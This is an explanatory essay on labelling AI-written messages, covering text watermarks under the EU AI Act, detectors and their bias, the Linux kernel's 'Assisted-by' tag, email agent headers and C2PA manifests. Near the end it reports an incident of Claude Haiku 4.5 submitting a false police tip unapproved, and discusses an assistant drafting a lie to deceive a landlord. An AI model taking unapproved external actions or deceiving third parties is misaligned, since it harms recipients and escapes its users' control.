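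Longer messages usually get only one kind of mark. The code requires both a watermark and signed metadata for text in a file such as a PDF or Word document. Free-form text, such as the words in a chat or on a web page, cannot carry metadata, so the code requires only a watermark. A hospital letter could therefore have both marks as a PDF but only the watermark once someone pastes the words into a patient portal.

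### Who may run the detector

Providers must normally offer a free detector to people who may encounter their systems' output. For watermarks in free-form text, however, the code lets them restrict access to verified experts, because the results may be unreliable or misleading. The experts include regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society organisations, but not patients, employees or landlords. The restriction is supposed to end once better detectors become standard.

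This is defensible given the false alarms, since a suspicious employee might treat a *z* of 2.3 as proof. But the recipient of a private message then has to rely on someone else to check it. Sander and colleagues describe a possible compromise in which a watermark uses two keys and the provider publishes one. Anyone could then run a weaker test, but only the provider could run the full one.

Recipients would also have to know which provider's detector to use, because each key reveals only its own watermark. Trying them all increases the risk of a false alarm. If ten independent detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts, the chance that at least one flags a given human-written text is about 10%. The code requires its signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared service or a public sign in the text indicating which detector to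 use. Puccetti suggests a central verifier that would accept a text from anyone and pass it to each participating provider.

### Polishing and rewriting

The marking requirement in Article 50(2) does not apply where an AI system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user gave it. The European Commission counts spelling and grammar correction and "minor stylistic polishing" as exempt. Providers must mark summaries, as well as rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning. For example, a provider need not mark a tenant's complaint about damp if the AI only corrected the grammar, but must do so if the AI also reorganised the letter, made it sterner and added a deadline.

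For light editing, the technology leads to much the same result as the law. A watermark can only affect words that the AI chooses, and most of a proofread letter is still in the sender's own words. Anthropic notes that a handful of corrections may be too few for a watermark to be detectable.

The Commission lists AI translations among the exempt uses, but Anthropic's models watermark them because the model chooses every word. A tenant who writes a letter in Portuguese and has Claude translate it may therefore send a watermarked letter even though every thought in it is their own.

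The guidelines also exempt assistive technology that helps people with disabilities communicate, if it "only transforms authentic human input". The man who writes with a single switch might not qualify, because the AI expanded his few words into four sentences. It depends on whether the extra sentences add anything new. His message would probably be too short to need a watermark, but the same question would arise with a longer letter.

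### Which providers watermark text

Providers of systems that were already on the EU market when Article 50 took effect had until 2 December to start marking their output (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). At least three of the largest providers have introduced text watermarks, though not for all users.

| Provider | Watermark | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini |
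| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Supported Claude models, worldwide |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible users in the EU; optional for customers who build on its models |

Google already watermarks most of the text its AI generates, according to ACS, an Australian professional body for technology workers. On 5 October, OpenAI announced a European rollout of watermarks, which it said would take some weeks. It has chosen not to make them a worldwide default. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology "with significant limitations". Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models must turn the watermark on themselves, so a letter from one of these products may be unmarked even though the same model would have marked it in ChatGPT.

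Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the supported models, which by early December included many that predate the law. Some of the older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control randomness in word choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model in Stanford's pilot, is not on the list. A US hospital that uses a newer Claude model would send marked drafts to its doctors even though no US rule requires the marking.

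Meta has released a watermark called TextSeal. The CADE Project's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere among the companies that signed the code's section for providers. Signing is a commitment and does not prove that any particular message carries a mark.

A missing watermark does not show whether AI drafted a message. The sender may have written it unaided, used a model that does not mark text, edited the draft heavily, or kept the message too short for a watermark to be detected.

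### Detectors that need no watermark

Other detectors look for signs of AI in the prose itself. They need no key, so they can examine text from any model, watermarked or not. Two signs Anthropic mentions are frequent use of the "not X but Y" construction and overuse of the word "quietly". Detection software combines many subtler patterns, usually found by training on large collections of human and AI text.

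These detectors have a mixed record. OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023 because it was too inaccurate. When Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested several in 2025, the best commercial detector, Pangram, produced very few false positives or false negatives, even on passages of 50 words or fewer. Open-source software did much worse. Some detectors are therefore better than guesswork, but Bontcheva and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that detection without a mark was not yet mature enough to meet the AI Act's requirements. They allow providers to restrict the results to experts here too.

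Edited text is harder to classify, partly because the right answer is unclear. If a manager writes an email, an AI rewrites it, and the manager restores half of the original sentences, neither "AI" nor "human" would describe the email accurately. A percentage would not show whether the AI had supplied the decision in the email or only changed the wording.

Detectors have wrongly flagged some groups of writers more often than others. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they rarely flagged essays by American schoolchildren. The likely reason is that these detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words. Newer detectors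 may be fairer, but a low average error rate does not show that the rate is low for every group.

A watermark test largely avoids this bias because the secret key has nothing to do with how a person writes. Someone with a small English vocabulary is about as likely as a novelist to use the favoured tokens by chance. But even a watermark that works correctly can put second-language writers at a disadvantage. OpenAI worried in 2024 that its detector could unfairly single out non-native speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their English. A landlord who learns only that AI was involved may think less of a tenant who used it this way than of a native speaker who needed no help.

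Even a good detector is risky to use on many people at once. If a university screened 5,000 extension requests that students had written themselves, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 50 of them. Those students could face the penalty for hidden AI use and would find it hard to clear themselves unless they had kept earlier drafts.

### What a perfect watermark would leave open

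A watermark with no misses or false alarms, even in a ten-word email, would still not show whether a doctor checked a draft before sending it unchanged. The model adds the watermark before the doctor sees the text, so the message has the same watermark whether or not the doctor read it.

The watermark would also reveal little about who supplied the thought. Anthropic acknowledges that its mark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. A manager who gave the chatbot a page of memories and one who typed a single line could both send fully marked condolence notes. An unmarked note would not prove sincerity either, since a manager could have copied it from a book of model letters.

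Current watermarks do not identify the sender either. Anthropic's carries no information about the user or their organisation, and OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds the mark. Under the Commission's guidelines, marking concerns how a text was produced, not who created it, and providers do not have to record a text's full history. Leaving out identity protects the privacy of people who use AI, but it also means the mark cannot show who approved the message.

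If a landlord receives an email accepting a new rent, a perfect detector would show that a model wrote it, but not whether the tenant chose the figure and approved the email or the agent did everything alone. Anthropic says that the watermark does not change who is legally responsible for a text. If the tenant later refuses to pay, the landlord will need evidence that the tenant authorised the agent or approved the offer.

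## What models and deployers should attach to a message

A perfect watermark could show a landlord that a model worded an email, but the landlord needs to know whether the tenant agreed to the rent. That has to come from an authorship signal, meaning anything attached to a message that tells people or software who or what wrote, reviewed or sent it. Four tests help to judge one:

1. Does it tell recipients what they need to know?
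2. Can a sender falsify it?
3. Does it survive forwarding and copying?
4. Whom does it burden?

No signal does well on all four. Recipients can read a plain sentence, but anyone can fake one. Signed data is much harder to fake, but most recipients will never see it.

### A sentence in the message

A disclosure such as "I drafted this email with AI" works in any mail program and stays with the message when someone forwards it or copies the whole text. But a sender can easily omit it or lie, so the burden falls on honest senders, including people who use AI because they struggle to write.

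The wording of a disclosure matters because "Written with AI assistance" could mean that AI corrected a comma or that it wrote a whole letter nobody read before it was sent. Computer science already has this problem. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 35 of 65 leading conferences had policies on disclosing AI use. Most of these policies were borrowed from four professional societies, none of which specified what details a disclosure should contain. Authors most often disclosed that AI had polished their text or edited their code, which researchers see less need to disclose. Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend sorting tasks into mandatory, recommended and optional disclosure and giving authors a template. A hospital could do the same for its AI-drafted messages.

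A more informative sentence names the reviewer: "An AI tool drafted this explanation. Maria Lopez, a registered nurse, compared it with your laboratory report on 3 December." The patient learns what someone checked and whom to ask. Under California's law, a nurse may review a message that goes out under a doctor's name, so naming the nurse would also correct the false impression that the doctor reviewed it.

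The line naming Lopez as the reviewer can be false, but in an organisation it is riskier to fake than a bare AI label, because she can object if she never saw the message. It adds less when the sender and the reviewer are the same person. It also exposes Lopez to angry calls, and to blame for a draft that her employer gave her thirty seconds to read. A clinic could instead print her role and a reference number, and keep her name in its records.

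### The Linux kernel's AI tag

Programmers have already tried a standard AI label on a large scale. Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, email proposed changes, called patches, for maintainers to review. Each accepted change becomes a commit, a permanent entry in the project's history. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the work.

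In 2026 the project also began to require an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI model. Contributors who left it out risked having their patches held up, according to *[PATCH] docs*, which added the rule to the contributor instructions. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, wanted the tag because he evaluates a patch differently if AI helped write it. Jeff Layton (2026), another developer, replied that nobody had explained what maintainers would do with the information. Vlastimil Babka, whom Lorenzo Stoakes (2026) quotes in the same debate, thought the rule was impossible to enforce because people who omitted the tag could deny using AI.

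Developers also complained that naming the model gave AI companies free advertising. In July, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed a shorter tag, "Assisted-by: LLM", and mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting patches. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested adding what the AI had done, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]", which would have been more useful to a reviewer than the model's name.

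By October the tag had largely failed. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in a forthcoming version carried it, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Many contributors did not know about the rule, and others deliberately ignored it. Kroah-Hartman changed his mind and supported removing it. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer mentions the tag.

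Linux kernel maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but they now prefer to read it in the cover letter, the email that introduces the patches, according to a news report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). The project still allows only a human to sign off, and that person must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* apply once a tool has created a "meaningful amount of content" and exclude trivial changes such as spelling corrections.

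Both practices would suit email, because the person who has to act on a message is told how AI was used when it matters, and a named human answers for the result. But kernel maintainers can manage without a reliable label because they are experts who examine a patch before accepting it, while a patient reading about a blood test usually needs one.

The blog LPAR objects that without the tag, nobody will be able to tell whether AI introduced a defect found later. A hospital would have the same problem if it learned that its drafting tool had been giving wrong advice about a drug. It would need to find every affected message, so its own records should identify the model even if the messages do not.

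### Fields in the email header

Every email has a header, a block of data for mail software, and recipients normally see only a few lines of it. RFC 5322, the email format standard, provides separate header fields for the author ("From") and for whoever transmits the message ("Sender"). Microsoft's *What do we mean when we refer to the 'sender'* quotes the standard's example of a secretary who sends a message for someone else, with the secretary's address under "Sender" and the author's under "From". An older version of the standard, reproduced in Connected's *SENDER / RESENT-SENDER*, explicitly allowed the sender to be a computer program.

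The fields contain email addresses, so this scheme seems to fit a tenant's AI agent only if the agent has its own address. If the agent writes from the tenant's account, "From" and "Sender" would be identical, and the standard discourages using "Sender" in that case. Providers could give each agent a separate address, and some mail programs would then show that the agent wrote "on behalf of" the tenant.

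Email's "From" and "Sender" fields work less well for a reply that an AI drafts and a doctor sends. A literal reading might put the AI under "From" and the doctor under "Sender". The patient would then see the software's name where they expect the person responsible for the advice. Neither field records who reviewed the message.

*Agent Attribution Header Fields* (Chuang and Gustafsson, 2026), a proposal by two Google engineers, defines an "Agent-of" field that marks an email as sent by an agent and gives the address of the human responsible for it. Recipients could then write to that person to have a misbehaving agent stopped. A companion field, readable only by software, can describe more complicated chains of responsibility. An agent that creates another should pass on the information about the responsible human.

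Mail software that uses these fields must first check a DKIM signature, which ties parts of a message to an internet domain, and confirm that the domain matches the responsible person's address. A fraudster writing from their own domain therefore could not falsely name a bank employee as the human behind an agent. But because the check only compares domains, it can't tell two Gmail users apart, and Google would have to stop one from naming the other as the responsible person.

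Chuang and Gustafsson call the field "simply a claim by the sender". It doesn't show whether the human approved the email, and it doesn't apply to an AI draft that a person sends. The proposal is an early, experimental draft that lapses on 21 December 2026 unless its authors renew it.

At least one company already sells something more detailed. MultiMail's *Machine-Readable AI Disclosure for Every Email Your Agent Sends* describes a signed header that identifies the agent's operator and its "oversight" setting. One value, "gated_send", presumably means that a person must release each email, though they could do so without reading it. MultiMail advertises that recipients can verify the header without trusting the sender, but they still have to trust MultiMail, because the signature proves only that MultiMail made the claim. The published example also contains no fingerprint of the email's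 text, so it doesn't tie the claim to particular words.

Another proposal, *AI Content Disclosure Header* (Abaris, 2026), would label web pages by how much AI contributed to them. It was not designed for email, but it could apply to the web pages where many patients read their doctors' messages. The label would cover the whole page, though, even if the page showed both a doctor's own words and an AI draft.

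Headers do badly on the third test. If the landlord copies the agent's email into a new message to a business partner, the header stays behind. *Identifying Email Forwarding* (Chuang, 2024) explains that mailing lists, which forward messages automatically, sometimes modify them and break the DKIM signature. Software would then have to ignore "Agent-of". Headers put little burden on senders, whose software can fill in the fields, but recipients gain nothing until mail programs display them.

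### Signed data hidden in the text

C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies, has a standard for attaching a signed record, called a manifest, to a file. The manifest describes where the file came from and what happened to it. Photographs and PDFs have room for such data, but plain text consists only of characters, so C2PA hides the manifest among them:

1. The software writes the manifest, includes a fingerprint of the visible text, and signs it.
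2. It converts each byte of the manifest into one of 256 invisible characters. These "variation selectors" normally choose between versions of a visible character.
3. It inserts the invisible characters into the text, where they travel along when someone copies it.

A 10,000-byte manifest would add 10,000 invisible characters, or about 39 kilobytes, to a condolence note with a few hundred visible characters.

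The signature makes a manifest hard to forge, but anyone can remove the manifest. The programming library *c2pa_unstructured_text* includes functions for both embedding and stripping manifests. If a doctor corrects even one value, the text no longer matches the fingerprint, and the doctor's software has to sign a new manifest. A patient who copies a single sentence may leave the manifest behind.

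C2PA's method also uses valid Unicode characters in a way the Unicode standard does not permit, according to *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026), a background paper for the committee that maintains the standard. The committee had already discussed a proposal for two special characters to declare AI use, and generally agreed that such information belongs in a document's formatting code, not among its characters. C2PA's specification reserves the hidden method for cases where nothing else is feasible. It offers a separate method for HTML, the format of web pages and many emails, as *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* sets out.

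A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since. If the model's provider signs, a recipient can confirm that the model produced the draft. If the clinic signs a statement that a nurse reviewed the message, the recipient can confirm that the clinic said so. That may help in a later dispute, but it doesn't prove that the nurse read the message. For most private messages, a signed PDF or an ordinary sentence would be simpler and would be enough.

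### Records kept by the deployer

The deployer can keep the fullest record and produce it when someone complains. A useful record would contain the model's draft, the message as sent, the reviewer's name, the time of approval and the files the reviewer opened. The deployer wouldn't need to attach it to the message, so forwarding could not damage it. But a patient needs a way to ask for it, such as a reference number at the foot of the message.

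Records do little for a patient who suspects nothing, which is why regulators would also have to audit reviews without waiting for complaints.

The deployer controls the records and could rewrite them after a complaint. To make such changes detectable, it can calculate a hash of each record, a short code derived from its contents, and print it in the message as the reference number. If anyone changed the record later, its hash would no longer match the one in the message. This check would not detect a record that was false from the start.

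Much of the burden of logging falls on employees. A log that shows which files a nurse opened also shows how long she spent on each message, and a manager could use it to hurry her. A clinic should therefore limit who may see the log and for what purpose. For example, a complainant needs to see only the part about their own message.

### Who knows what

A message passes from the model to a mail program to the recipient, and each has information that the others lack. The model has the instructions and the draft but no information about what happens next. It cannot truthfully write "reviewed by Dr. Lee", because nobody has reviewed the draft yet. The mail program should add that line after Dr. Lee approves the text, and remove it if the text changes. The kernel's ban on AI sign-offs follows the same logic.

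The model can still make an honest review easier. It can mark facts that someone should verify, such as a date or a dose that it did not find in the source material. The kernel's documentation similarly requires an AI assistant to report explicitly when it could not build or test a fix. In a condolence note, the model can leave a gap for the manager to fill with a memory of the employee's mother. A mail program could block the note from being sent until the gap is gone.

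A reviewer may check only the marked facts and, because of automation bias, will probably trust the rest more than they should. A model also can't mark an omission it hasn't noticed. Gaps are harder to skip than marks, although the manager could still fill one with something as vague as "she was lovely".

Developers' rules for their models affect what a draft may invent. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants Claude to behave. It tells Claude not to deceive anyone it interacts with and never to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It does not treat a persuasive essay written on request as a lie, because Claude is not sincerely asserting the content. A letter in a user's voice seems acceptable for the same reason, since the user will be asserting its content.

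OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, included an example in 2025 of a user who asks what is on the assistant's bucket list because the question appears on a job application. In the recommended reply, the assistant answers as the applicant would, instead of objecting that an AI has no such list. This is a sensible reading of the request, but the ambitions in the reply may not be the applicant's. It would be safer for the assistant to offer several possibilities and ask which are true. The risk is greater when the invented detail is an experience, such as a visit to the employee's mother in hospital.

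Suppose a landlord asks whether AI wrote a tenant's complaint about damp, and the tenant tells Claude to draft the answer "No, I wrote it all myself". Although Claude would be writing in the tenant's voice, it would be helping to deceive the landlord. Anthropic's constitution lists not deceiving third parties on a client's behalf among the standards of a good professional. By that standard, Claude should decline to write the sentence and could offer a truthful one, such as "I used AI for the English, but the facts are mine."

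The mail program can record whether the sender opened the draft, what they changed and when they approved it. The deployer knows who the reviewer is, whether they hold a licence and how many other drafts they had to read that day. A provider that promises "human-reviewed" messages on a clinic's behalf therefore has no way of knowing whether the promise is true.

### Agents that send messages themselves

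Personal agents can send messages that no person has approved. OpenAI's Dots can send email and make purchases through a user's connected accounts, and can act without being asked. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, a rival agent. With so many users, these products' default settings will largely determine what recipients learn.

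The EU's AI Act requires providers to design agents that send messages for someone so that people learn they are dealing with an AI. The act doesn't require the agent to name the person it acts for, but the European Commission's non-binding guidelines ask for that too. Providers would do well to make both disclosures the default everywhere, because recipients outside the EU have the same need to know. The strictest alternative is the Linux kernel's rule that an AI assistant "must never send anything itself". That makes sense for reports to busy maintainers, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent that someone uses to handle routine mail.

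Standing approval is a compromise in which the tenant authorises a kind of message in advance instead of approving each email. An approval that covers "anything about my flat" is close to no approval. A better one would name the landlord, set a maximum rent and lease length, and expire at the end of the month. The agent would have to ask the tenant before going beyond those limits.

The agent should tell the landlord whether it has authority to agree a rent or whether the tenant must confirm any offer. It need not reveal the tenant's maximum rent, since that would weaken the tenant's negotiating position. The agent could open with "I am an AI agent acting for Ana Silva. I can discuss terms, but she will confirm any agreement herself."

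The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state in the United States has adopted, lets an "electronic agent" form a binding contract with a person. It defines an electronic agent as a program that can act without anyone reviewing what it does. An email counts as the tenant's if it was the tenant's act, and the official comments extend this to the acts of the tenant's electronic agent. The tenant therefore can't escape the agreement merely because they never read the emails. Cases where the agent misunderstood or exceeded its instructions are harder, because the drafters mostly had simpler programs in mind, such as automatic ordering systems.

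A notice that mentions AI should also state who is responsible for the message, and should not be used to shift blame to the software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong refund advice from its website's chatbot, and rejected the company's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. People already tend to hold a conversation partner less responsible when they know that smart replies supplied the words.

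In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders without anyone approving the message. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers unintended actions by Claude on real websites. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal. The police called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

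None of the proposed email headers would have helped, because the tip went through a website. A line in the tip naming Anthropic and giving a contact address might have let the police raise the alarm much sooner. But it would be unwise to rely on the model to add such a line while it is misbehaving. The software that connects a model to the outside world should attach the identification itself and block messages to recipients that nobody has authorised.

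### The case for attaching nothing

Opponents of labels can point to the disclosure penalty, which affects even people who need help to write. Labels can also reveal private information, such as a sender's disability or the software that a business uses. Kroah-Hartman knew of companies that refused to let their model's name appear in the kernel's tags.

These objections are strongest when the sender supplied the thought and AI improved only the wording, and weak when an AI agent acts for the sender. A landlord who doesn't know that software is negotiating may misjudge what the tenant has agreed to, and the tenant's interest in privacy doesn't justify hiding the software's role.

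People may also stop reading a label that appears on every message. This is a good reason to omit labels for spelling corrections and light rewriting, and to let a clinic give its patients one general notice. Individual messages would then include only the details that vary, such as who checked the values.

The most serious objection to labels is that they make unlabelled mail look more human than it is. If half of the kernel's patches involved AI and, as in October, about 10% of all patches carried the tag, then 90 of every 100 patches would have no tag, and 40 of those 90 would involve AI. A maintainer who assumed that an untagged patch involved no AI would be wrong 44% of the time, hardly less than the 50% for patches in general. In email, the senders with the most to hide, such as fraudsters, are the least likely to label their messages.

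But ending labels would not make recipients less naive. Zhu and Molnar's participants assumed a person had written an unlabelled email even though they had seen no labels on other emails. It is better to teach people that a missing label means nothing, and to use labels for positive claims that someone can be held to, such as "Maria Lopez compared this with your laboratory report".

### Signals for the five stages

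The table is an original proposal, and no law or standard requires this combination. Messages should carry more information when the sender has paid less attention to them, because the recipient then has less reason to assume that a person endorses the words.

| Stage | What to attach | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | Nothing | A correction can change a drug's name without the sender noticing |
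| Rewriting of the sender's own text | Nothing by default; a short note if the recipient is judging the writing itself | Senders will describe whole AI drafts as rewriting |
| AI draft that the sender reads and edits where needed | For factual messages, a line stating that AI drafted the text and who checked what, with a record of the draft and the final version; for personal messages, the sender's own words, or an admission that AI supplied them | Careful senders lose goodwill, and careless ones can copy the same line |
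| AI draft that the sender approves after a glance | A statement that AI wrote the text and nobody has checked it in detail, with a way to reach a person | Few senders will admit this, so most will claim to have reviewed the draft |
| Message that an agent sends with no approval | An opening notice that names the person it acts for and states whether it can commit them; a header such as "Agent-of" where the mail program supports it; a log of the agent's instructions and any standing approval | The recipient cannot verify the authority that the notice claims |
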